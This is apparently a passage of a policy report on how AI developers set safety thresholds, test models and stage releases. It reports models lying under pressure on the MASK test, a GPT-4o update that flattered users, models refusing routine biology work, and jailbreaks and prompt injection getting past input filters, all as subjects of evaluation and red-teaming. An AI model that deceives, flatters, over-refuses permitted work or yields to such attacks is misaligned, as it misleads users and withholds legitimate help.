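xAI's risk management framework, published on 20 August 2025, set two conditions for deploying a system (xAI, 2025). The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of lying under pressure. In MASK, testers first ask a model a question neutrally to establish what it "believes", then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

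Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a newly released coding model. xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for programming tools, although a limit designed for a chatbot may not suit them. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat, which was why it had run the test.

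A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out the breach and called the thresholds "near-meaningless", because meeting them would be little evidence of safety. The post is right that 50 percent is a strange limit for dishonesty. It also noted that xAI had not specified whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This can decide whether a model passes. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions in the ordinary test and 20 percent when the tester added a prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack the system. These are not answer rates, since the model itself may refuse questions the filter misses. If they were, the system would be within the limit in the first test and at four times the limit in the second.

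The framework that xAI (2025) issued at the end of December kept both limits, but the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 omits them. The new version still makes acceptable risk a condition of release. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but gives no figures for them and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, but nobody outside the company can check this from the published documents.

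The same card replaces MASK with "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9 percent on the new version. The correction may well be justified, since an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But readers can't compare the new figure with the old limit, and the company that had to meet the limit also rewrote the scoring.

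As supporters of numerical tests would expect, anyone could compare xAI's 71.9 with its limit of 50 and see that the company had broken its own rule. That would have been impossible if the rule had required "acceptable honesty". But the limit did not hold back the launch, because xAI was free to ignore it and later remove it. A limit set in advance restrains a developer only if somebody else can enforce it or if missing it would be embarrassing enough.

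### How much testing a small number needs

A regulator might want a stricter threshold than 90 percent, such as fewer than one dangerous answer in 100,000. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, so the developer would need 300,000 answers without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 answers.

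The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of exchanges, so the same rate means more expected failures when people use the model more.

| Failure rate | Clean answers needed to show that the rate is lower | Expected failures in 10,000 exchanges | Expected failures in a billion exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
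| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.001 | 100 |

If a model fails on average once in 100,000 exchanges, a demo with 10,000 exchanges has about a 10 percent chance of producing any failures, while a product with a billion exchanges would produce about 10,000. The product's owner could probably accept that many rude remarks, but the same number of replies encouraging suicidal users to kill themselves would be a disaster.

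To show, at the same confidence, that the expected number of failures over N exchanges is below k, a team needs about 3N/k test answers without a failure. Showing that the number is below one for the demo takes 30,000 test answers, three times as many as the demo itself will produce, so a small team would do better to limit the number of visitors and read the logs. For the mass product, the same standard would take three billion test answers, which is impractical. Tests before release can show that a mass product's failure rate is low, but not that it will have few failures. Its owner has to deal with the remaining failures while people are using it, through filters, monitoring and quick repairs.

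Differences in scale count against using one pass mark for every release. A failure rate that is harmless in a demo can mean thousands of injured people in a product, so a mark strict enough for the product would create pointless work for the demo's team. The Chinese standard sets the same pass marks for every service, but it partly accounts for scale by requiring the number of monitoring staff to suit the size of the service.

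Test prompts are also usually more hostile than users' messages. Developers can partly avoid this problem by forecasting rates from real conversations.

### Correcting for the grader

A person grading one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours to grade 300,000 answers, so a developer would use software. If the software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about 300 of them, while a model that fails once in 100,000 answers will have produced about three real failures. People can review the 300 flagged answers and clear them, but they won't see the failures that the software missed. If the software catches only half of the failures, finding none in 300,000 answers is no stronger evidence than finding none in 150,000 with a perfect grader.

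For higher failure rates, a developer can correct the total if it knows how often the grader errs. Recall is the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and the false positive rate is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The flagged answers are a mixture of the two:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

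The dialogue classifier that Dinan and colleagues tested in 2021 had a recall of 49.3 percent, and its published results imply a false positive rate of about 15.9 percent. If it flagged 17.8 percent of one model's answers and 22.2 percent of another's, the second model would look slightly worse. Correcting for the classifier's errors gives a rate of (17.8 − 15.9) / (49.3 − 15.9), or about 6 percent, for the first model and about 19 percent, roughly three times as high, for the second. With a limit of 10 percent, both models would fail on the raw figures, but only the second would fail on the corrected ones.

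The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the ones used to check it. This is a large assumption, because different models phrase things differently. If the false positive rate on the new answers were 10 percent instead of 15.9, the corrected rates would be about 20 and 31 percent, and both models would fail after all. If it were 18 percent, the first model's corrected rate would be below zero, and the developer could at least see that something was wrong.

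Correction also magnifies chance variation. In a test of 180 answers, the number Dinan and colleagues used for each setting, 17.8 and 22.2 percent correspond to 32 and 40 flagged answers. Given sampling error alone, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22 percent for the first model and from about 1 to 37 percent for the second, so the apparent threefold gap between them could easily be due to chance.

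A pass mark can be worthless if the grader is weak. The word list in the same tests caught about 7 percent of unsafe remarks. If all of a model's answers were unsafe in the same way, that list would pass 93 percent of them, enough to meet the Chinese mark. China's standard allows keywords in its software check and requires a list of at least 10,000, which should work better than this one did, but the separate check of 1,000 answers by people is the more important safeguard. If the developer used the same questions for both checks, it would also learn how often its software was wrong about that model, which it needs to know to make the correction.

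### Teaching to the test

One objection to fixed tests is that a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, which makes the score weak evidence of how the model would answer other questions. The Chinese standard comes close to recommending such training. It suggests making a model safer by building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using the bank to improve the model, and then testing again. This is ordinary engineering, but the developer also builds the question bank for the assessment, and the instructions for building it don't require the two banks to contain different questions.

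A developer can also train a model to satisfy a test's rule without serving the rule's purpose. AILuminate counts medical or financial advice as a violation if it comes without a disclaimer. A model that learned to add "consult a professional" to every answer would score better on this hazard, even if its advice stayed the same. The rule also counts claims that dangerous activities are perfectly safe as violations, which limits how much disclaimers can help.

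Grok 4.6's results are consistent with the worry. On xAI's own collection of standard jailbreaks, some public and some found internally, the model gave forbidden help in 0.04 percent of cases, down from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public test, the rate rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. xAI may have trained mainly against attacks it already knew, though the difference could have other causes.

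Supporters of fixed tests reply that somebody other than the developer should hold the questions, keep them secret and replace them often. This is a good reply, and the monthly updates in the Chinese standard partly do this, but new questions make scores hard to compare again. If a model scores 92 percent in May and its successor scores 89 percent in June, the June questions may simply have been harder. The tester can find out by running the old model on the new questions. Unlike a fixed 90 percent pass mark, AILuminate's relative grades have a similar check built in, provided that MLCommons runs the reference models on each new set, because those models will also do worse on harder questions.

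### Averages that hide the worst failures

The Chinese standard requires the main question bank to have at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk, but only 20 on each of the other 14 risks, which include endangering someone's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 20 on health, a model could give dangerous answers to all 20, answer everything else acceptably, and score 99 percent.

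A single average also hides differences between settings. Grok Code Fast 1's rate of answering harmful requests in xAI's chat test rounded to 0.00, but it complied with 17 percent of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which tests models that use tools.

The usual answer is to set a separate pass mark for each kind of harm, stricter for the more severe ones. MLCommons already grades each hazard separately as well as overall. But a strict mark requires a large sample of questions about that harm. A perfect score on 20 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, and a perfect score on 50 with a rate of up to nearly 6 percent. To show that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 health questions, a developer would need about 3,000 health answers without a failure, more than the smallest question bank China permits for all 31 risks together. Testing on this scale is worthwhile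 for a few grave harms but impractical for all 31 risks.

### Whose idea of safety?

As Dinan and colleagues argued, what counts as safe language varies between cultures and people. A tester in China might mark a model down for undermining national unity if it gave a frank account of a separatist movement, while a tester elsewhere might count declining to discuss the movement as a false refusal. No pass mark will settle this, because the testers disagree about which answer is right.

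The Chinese risks and the AILuminate hazards still overlap more than one might expect. Both include hatred or discrimination, pornography, defamation, invasion of privacy and breaches of intellectual property. Outside the political risks, the lists often differ only in emphasis. AILuminate names suicide and child sexual exploitation as separate hazards, while the Chinese list uses broader headings and adds discrimination by occupation and region. Countries could therefore share tests for the common hazards and keep their own for the rest. They would still have to write the questions separately in each language, because a model that responds safely in one language may not do so in another. MLCommons has a practice version in Chinese that uses the same grading scale, but that doesn't guarantee that the questions are equally hard. Supporters of fixed tests can accept all this, but they would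 have to stop asking every model to pass the same test.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses everything would pass a test that only limits harmful answers. China guards against this with two refusal marks, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. A developer has to meet each mark separately.

A more demanding test, from the biology software company LatchBio, combines routine biological tasks with 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled data file. A model that reacts to words such as "toxin" will refuse the routine tasks and carry out the dangerous ones. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, and that no other model tested exceeded 50 percent on both.

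LatchBio averages the two results into a single score, and xAI considers refusing routine biology as serious a risk as aiding misuse because refusals could slow down people who are trying to detect an outbreak. Such delays can be harmful, but aiding misuse is the graver error because no one can take back a working recipe for a pathogen, while an epidemiologist whose request is refused can try again or use another tool. Two separate pass marks, with the stricter one for aiding misuse, would suit this case better than an average.

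Grok 4.6 would miss both Chinese refusal marks by a wide margin on LatchBio's tasks, and every other model tested would miss at least one. But the same model complied with 0.93 percent of requests in xAI's own general refusal test, which uses harmful requests typical of consumer chat. The Chinese mark allows 5 percent. A 95 percent mark can be trivial or out of reach depending on how obvious the danger in the questions is, and the Chinese standard lets the developer write those questions.

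## The view that checks should rise with capability and release should be gradual

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and they require stronger protection as a model acquires them. For less serious faults, they rely partly on gradual release. They give a few people access to the model, then more, while staff watch what happens and fix what they can.

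The main reason to treat the two differently is that some harms are reversible. If a chatbot insults a hundred trial users, its developer can fix the fault before more people use it. The developer can't undo help with a biological weapon, so it has to test for that ability before giving outsiders access. Neither method works well for harm to distressed users, because it may appear only in use and be irreversible for the person harmed.

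### Staged release, from GPT-2 to the API

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued text but was not trained for conversation. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and published the weights of a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

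The delay gave researchers time to study the model and ways of detecting its text. But because the weights were open, OpenAI could learn only of misuse that came to light elsewhere. A small model's good record was also weak evidence that a larger one would be safe, since the worry was about what the larger model could do.

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and in June 2020 began giving developers and researchers access through an API. It started with a private beta, tried new uses with a small number of customers, limited how much each customer could generate, and reviewed incidents. It dropped the waiting list once it was more confident in its ability to detect misuse.

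OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is the best historical argument for gradual release. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, but many of them wanted something else, such as advertisements for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

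Testing before release would not have corrected these mistakes, because the testers shared the assumptions behind them. Still, the account comes from OpenAI, which makes money by releasing models, and it covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. OpenAI also admits that it filtered GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it might have because it first thought of the model as an internal research artifact, a choice that gradual release couldn't undo.

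### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer may still release a model that reaches the threshold if the safeguards are good enough, so reaching it is not the same as failing a test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and as early as development for one at Critical.

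Anthropic describes its thresholds by whom the model could help. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a model that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

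The process starts with tests of the dangerous ability. For cybersecurity, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network. The testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a poorly prompted model will look safer than it is. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026).

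Next, the developer compares the results with the threshold. In June 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity. Its two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack, but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. Six weeks later OpenAI was testing a newer model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that test results and expert assessments had left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra. Acting when a level can't be ruled out is stricter than waiting for proof that the model is dangerous, and the difference matters most when the evidence is mixed.

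The developer then adds safeguards. Anthropic planned four layers in 2024:

- access controls, which vary with the user and the purpose
- classifiers, which screen prompts and answers as they appear
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model
- rapid repair when somebody finds a new jailbreak

The developer then has to test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic pays outsiders who can get past its protections, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a project to outperform them all combined. The company built an automated attacker and compared its discoveries with those from the bounty programmes, using attacks on the biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It declared the goal met in October. Such tests can change a model before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary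 on OpenAI's card for those two models, notes that OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak.

At OpenAI, company leaders decide whether to release a model after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve it. This extra check is sensible because a company can use that argument to justify almost any release.

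A model can be released even when it is rated at the highest risk level. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it classed both Astra and Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz reports that Astra was also the first model rated High for self-improvement that the company had released to outsiders. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the level openly, but doubts that its steps against self-improvement risks would be enough "if it mattered most".

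### What changed after 2025

Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and on 2 December it still listed July's version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

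The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that their models won't make even state-backed users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unconditionally, but it promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one can show they have contained the risk and that it can't yet match them. It reasons that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

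Anthropic also replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement to argue that the risk is acceptable. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. The change from lists to arguments suits a field where controls go out of date quickly, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument.

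OpenAI's 2025 framework introduced a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as reported in AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and added a public document for its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

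In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz criticised the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, had added one for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Two of the three developers therefore now have a formal level for a danger that matters for dialogue models because it works through conversation, though it concerns large-scale manipulation rather than manipulation of one lonely user.

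### What a system card reports about conversation

A system card is a developer's long report on the safety testing behind a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a recent example for general-purpose models. Much of it concerns ordinary conversation. OpenAI tested the models on disallowed content, with separate tests for difficult prompts and for users under 18. It also tested them on jailbreaks, including attempts spread over several turns, and checked their answers about health and mental health. Another test looked for false statements in the kinds of cases that users had reported.

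The table gives scores from OpenAI's August card for ChatGPT on two kinds of disallowed content. The prompts were deliberately challenging, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Violent wrongdoing | Nonviolent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.987 |
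| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.957 | 0.990 |

The models clearly improved over the six versions, but the latest step is less clear. Sol did better than the June model on nonviolent wrongdoing and slightly worse on violent wrongdoing. If each score came from 1,000 prompts, Sol would have failed on 41 of the violent prompts and the June model on 33, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on the nonviolent prompts would have fallen from 13 to 3, which is harder to attribute to chance.

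Readers can make this comparison only because all the scores are in one table. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, since it changes its policies, graders and questions over time.

OpenAI was late to address mental health and emotional reliance. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In October it changed ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this change reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent, and adds baseline tests for mental health and emotional reliance. A relative reduction doesn't show how many bad answers remain. The rate could have fallen from 10 in 100 to between 2 and 3.5, or from 50 to between 10 and 17.5.

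Long conversations need a different kind of test because a user's state and the model's replies affect each other over time. The October 2026 card includes mental health tests in which a program plays a difficult user through a changing conversation. This is an advance on the 2021 tests by Dinan and colleagues, which graded single replies. Tests with simulated users can measure whether the model encourages reliance, but not whether people come to rely on it, because a simulated user can't become dependent on the model.

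According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Improving on both is better evidence than improving on either alone. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves more safely when the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request, which is closer to how a person in distress might write.

Few of these results could block a launch under a published rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess the High and Critical thresholds from "additional informational assessments". The threshold evaluations determine which safeguards a model needs, and the framework doesn't allow the release if those safeguards are inadequate. The results on disallowed content, mental health, emotional reliance and false refusals have no equivalent threshold. OpenAI says it uses such evaluations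 as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Managers may well delay a model that does badly on them, but an outsider can't tell what score would cause a delay.

### Letting people in by steps

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small number of companies on 26 June 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) describes this limited release as part of the company's engagement with the US government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards and planned to make the models generally available later. By August it was publishing test results for the ChatGPT versions of Sol and Luna.

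OpenAI took a gradual approach to the strictness of its safeguards as well as to the number of users. Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they also blocked some legitimate users. OpenAI let those users retry the request on a less capable model and said it would reduce the inconvenience as it learned from real use. When a model might help with an attack, it is safer to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later.

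A developer can also run a trial with a few thousand ordinary users, or let people opt in to an early version. The advantage of an opt-in trial is that users know they are testing something, but enthusiasts who volunteer may not behave like everyone else. To avoid this bias, the developer can give the new model to a small random share of users and compare their conversations with those of people still using the old one.

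A small trial can reveal fairly rare faults. If a model fails once in 100,000 exchanges, a trial of 200,000 exchanges will produce two failures on average, with about an 86 percent chance of at least one. If monitoring catches half the failures, the chance of noticing one is still about 63 percent. But a fault that occurs once in 10 million exchanges has only a 2 percent chance of appearing in the trial.

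These figures also depend on trial users resembling later ones. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview were a good choice for limiting cyber misuse because OpenAI knew who they were, but a preview limited to known companies could reveal little about how the model would treat a lonely teenager. A trial of a few weeks will also miss emotional reliance that takes months to develop. To learn about everyday harm, a developer needs a longer trial with a wider range of people, which exposes some of them to that harm.

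Developers have to act on what monitoring finds. One option is rollback, which means replacing the new model with the previous one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Rollback limits further harm but does not undo harm already done. The developer has to keep the old model ready and should decide before release what would trigger the switch. Otherwise the people who have just launched the product must decide under pressure whether a few alarming reports justify withdrawing it.

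### Do the thresholds move?

Critics argue that a threshold offers little protection if the developer can rewrite it as a model approaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside rating of twelve companies' frameworks, found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. A more recent case for the critics is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

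Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in April and again in July 2026. Since the July change, a steady overall rate of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if AI tools have made it much faster than it would otherwise have been. The company argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that progress may continue without accelerating if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI. The argument is coherent, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

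In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. Even so, a threshold is hard to apply if the company can't tell within several months whether a model has crossed it.

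The developers reply that they wrote these thresholds before anyone knew what the abilities would look like, and that changing a bad definition is better than keeping it. Anthropic publishes a log of changes with each version, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had acknowledged in February that showing a model had not reached the older version required more subjective judgement than it liked. The reply is convincing where a company corrects a definition and explains why. It is less convincing for the promise to pause, because Anthropic dropped that to avoid falling behind less careful rivals, and doing so did not make its own models less dangerous.

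Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and argued for laws that would bind everyone. The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but because it is voluntary, the company can also choose to end it.

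### Everyday harm

The thresholds barely address most of what goes wrong in conversation, since a model needs no special ability to give bad advice. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and a product with enough users could in principle cause that many, one person at a time, without using any of the three tracked abilities.

The developers answer that they handle these harms elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately limits its policy to catastrophic risks and relies on its usage policy and other research for the rest. OpenAI can point to its conversation tests, including the finding that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

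Separating the two kinds of work is reasonable, since a team that studies pathogens isn't the right one to judge a conversation about grief. But only the work on dangerous capabilities has a limit that can block a release. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas, and rated it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group and OpenAI may have different standards, but OpenAI has published no limit for these harms that would settle whether the product should have launched. It could set one and keep its capability thresholds, for example by refusing to release to teenagers any model that does worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about suicide.

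### Testing on the public

Gradual release also exposes early users to faults that nobody has found yet. Participants in a medical trial give informed consent, and an ethics committee decides whether the risk is justified, but people who ask a chatbot for help have usually agreed only to its terms of service.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the view that some faults can be found only by releasing a model, and that starting with a small release exposes fewer people to them. Delaying a new model can also leave people using a less safe one, since newer models often do better on OpenAI's safety tests. Had the company held back its October 2025 update for another six months of trials, people in distress would have kept using the worse version during that time.

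This defence works well for an improvement to an existing product, or for a small trial with adults who know they are in one. It works badly when a new kind of product goes straight to millions of people, including children, before its developer has finished designing tests for the harm in question. GPT-5 was in that position for two months. A developer can meet part of the objection by telling users they are in a trial, excluding minors until adults have used the model for some time, and publishing in advance what would make it withdraw the model.

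## The view that outsiders should be satisfied before release

A developer that publishes its conditions for withdrawing a product still decides for itself whether they have been met. Some people think that, before releasing a model, a developer should instead have to convince someone who gains nothing from the launch that the model is safe enough.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for dialogue models. A model that passes a test may still have faults that the test missed. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it based on that result, but a developer that has to show the model is safe may need to run a much larger test first.

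The main argument for outside judgement is about incentives, because a developer collects the income from a launch while much of the harm falls on other people. The developer also chooses its own tests and writes its own report, which can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. Suppose a flawed model has a 30 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests. It then has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one, so a developer that reports only its best result can usually report a pass.

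Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also admitted, in a passage quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A few months earlier, he had compared advanced models to aircraft and argued for blocking or reversing the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the incentives but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

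Outsiders have incentives of their own, though. People will blame an evaluator for approving a harmful product, but hardly anyone will blame it for the benefits lost when it delays a good one. An outside evaluator should therefore have to consider those lost benefits as well.

### What developers' own assurances leave out

In the broadest comparison of developers' written commitments, published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

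On oversight, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Most scored near zero for committing to look for unidentified risks. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The study also gives credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, one of its authors, had led the development of the benchmark. Even so, a low score is a serious problem for anyone who can judge the company only by its document.

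Developers sometimes publish no safety document at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Two cases don't show how common the problem is, but in both, the developer alone decided whether it owed the public an account.

A test of a product already on sale gives more direct evidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the full version of the assessment in which Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, rated the product an unacceptable risk. The product is a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that OpenAI applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in the five weeks before the launch on 18 August 2026, then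 ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then checked what ChatGPT offered to accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of the 201 answers that | Before launch | After launch |
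|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent is about six answers and could easily be chance. About 20 fewer answers named a hotline, which is harder to attribute to chance, and on depression prompts the rate dropped from 63 percent to 3. But ChatGPT named a hotline in 58 percent of answers about substance use, up from 4, and reviewers considered much of its advice clinically sound. It also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one, and teenagers who see such referrals constantly may stop reading them.

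The institute fails a product that does badly on a few severe harms, even if it does well elsewhere. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* gives 95 percent as the current minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell below the institute's threshold on three of the five severe harms.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings might not explain the differences. All the testers worked from the San Francisco Bay Area, none used voice mode, and the institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Tests by adults posing as teenagers in crisis also can't show how often real teenagers get a bad answer. OpenAI disputed the findings, objecting that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report.

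These limits weaken the before-and-after comparison more than they weaken the finding that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the warranted referrals. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, written after the announcement, the institute said it had not yet had a chance to test the new mode. It later needed about five weeks to do so. With access that long before the launch, it could have reported the drop in hotlines while OpenAI still had time to fix it.

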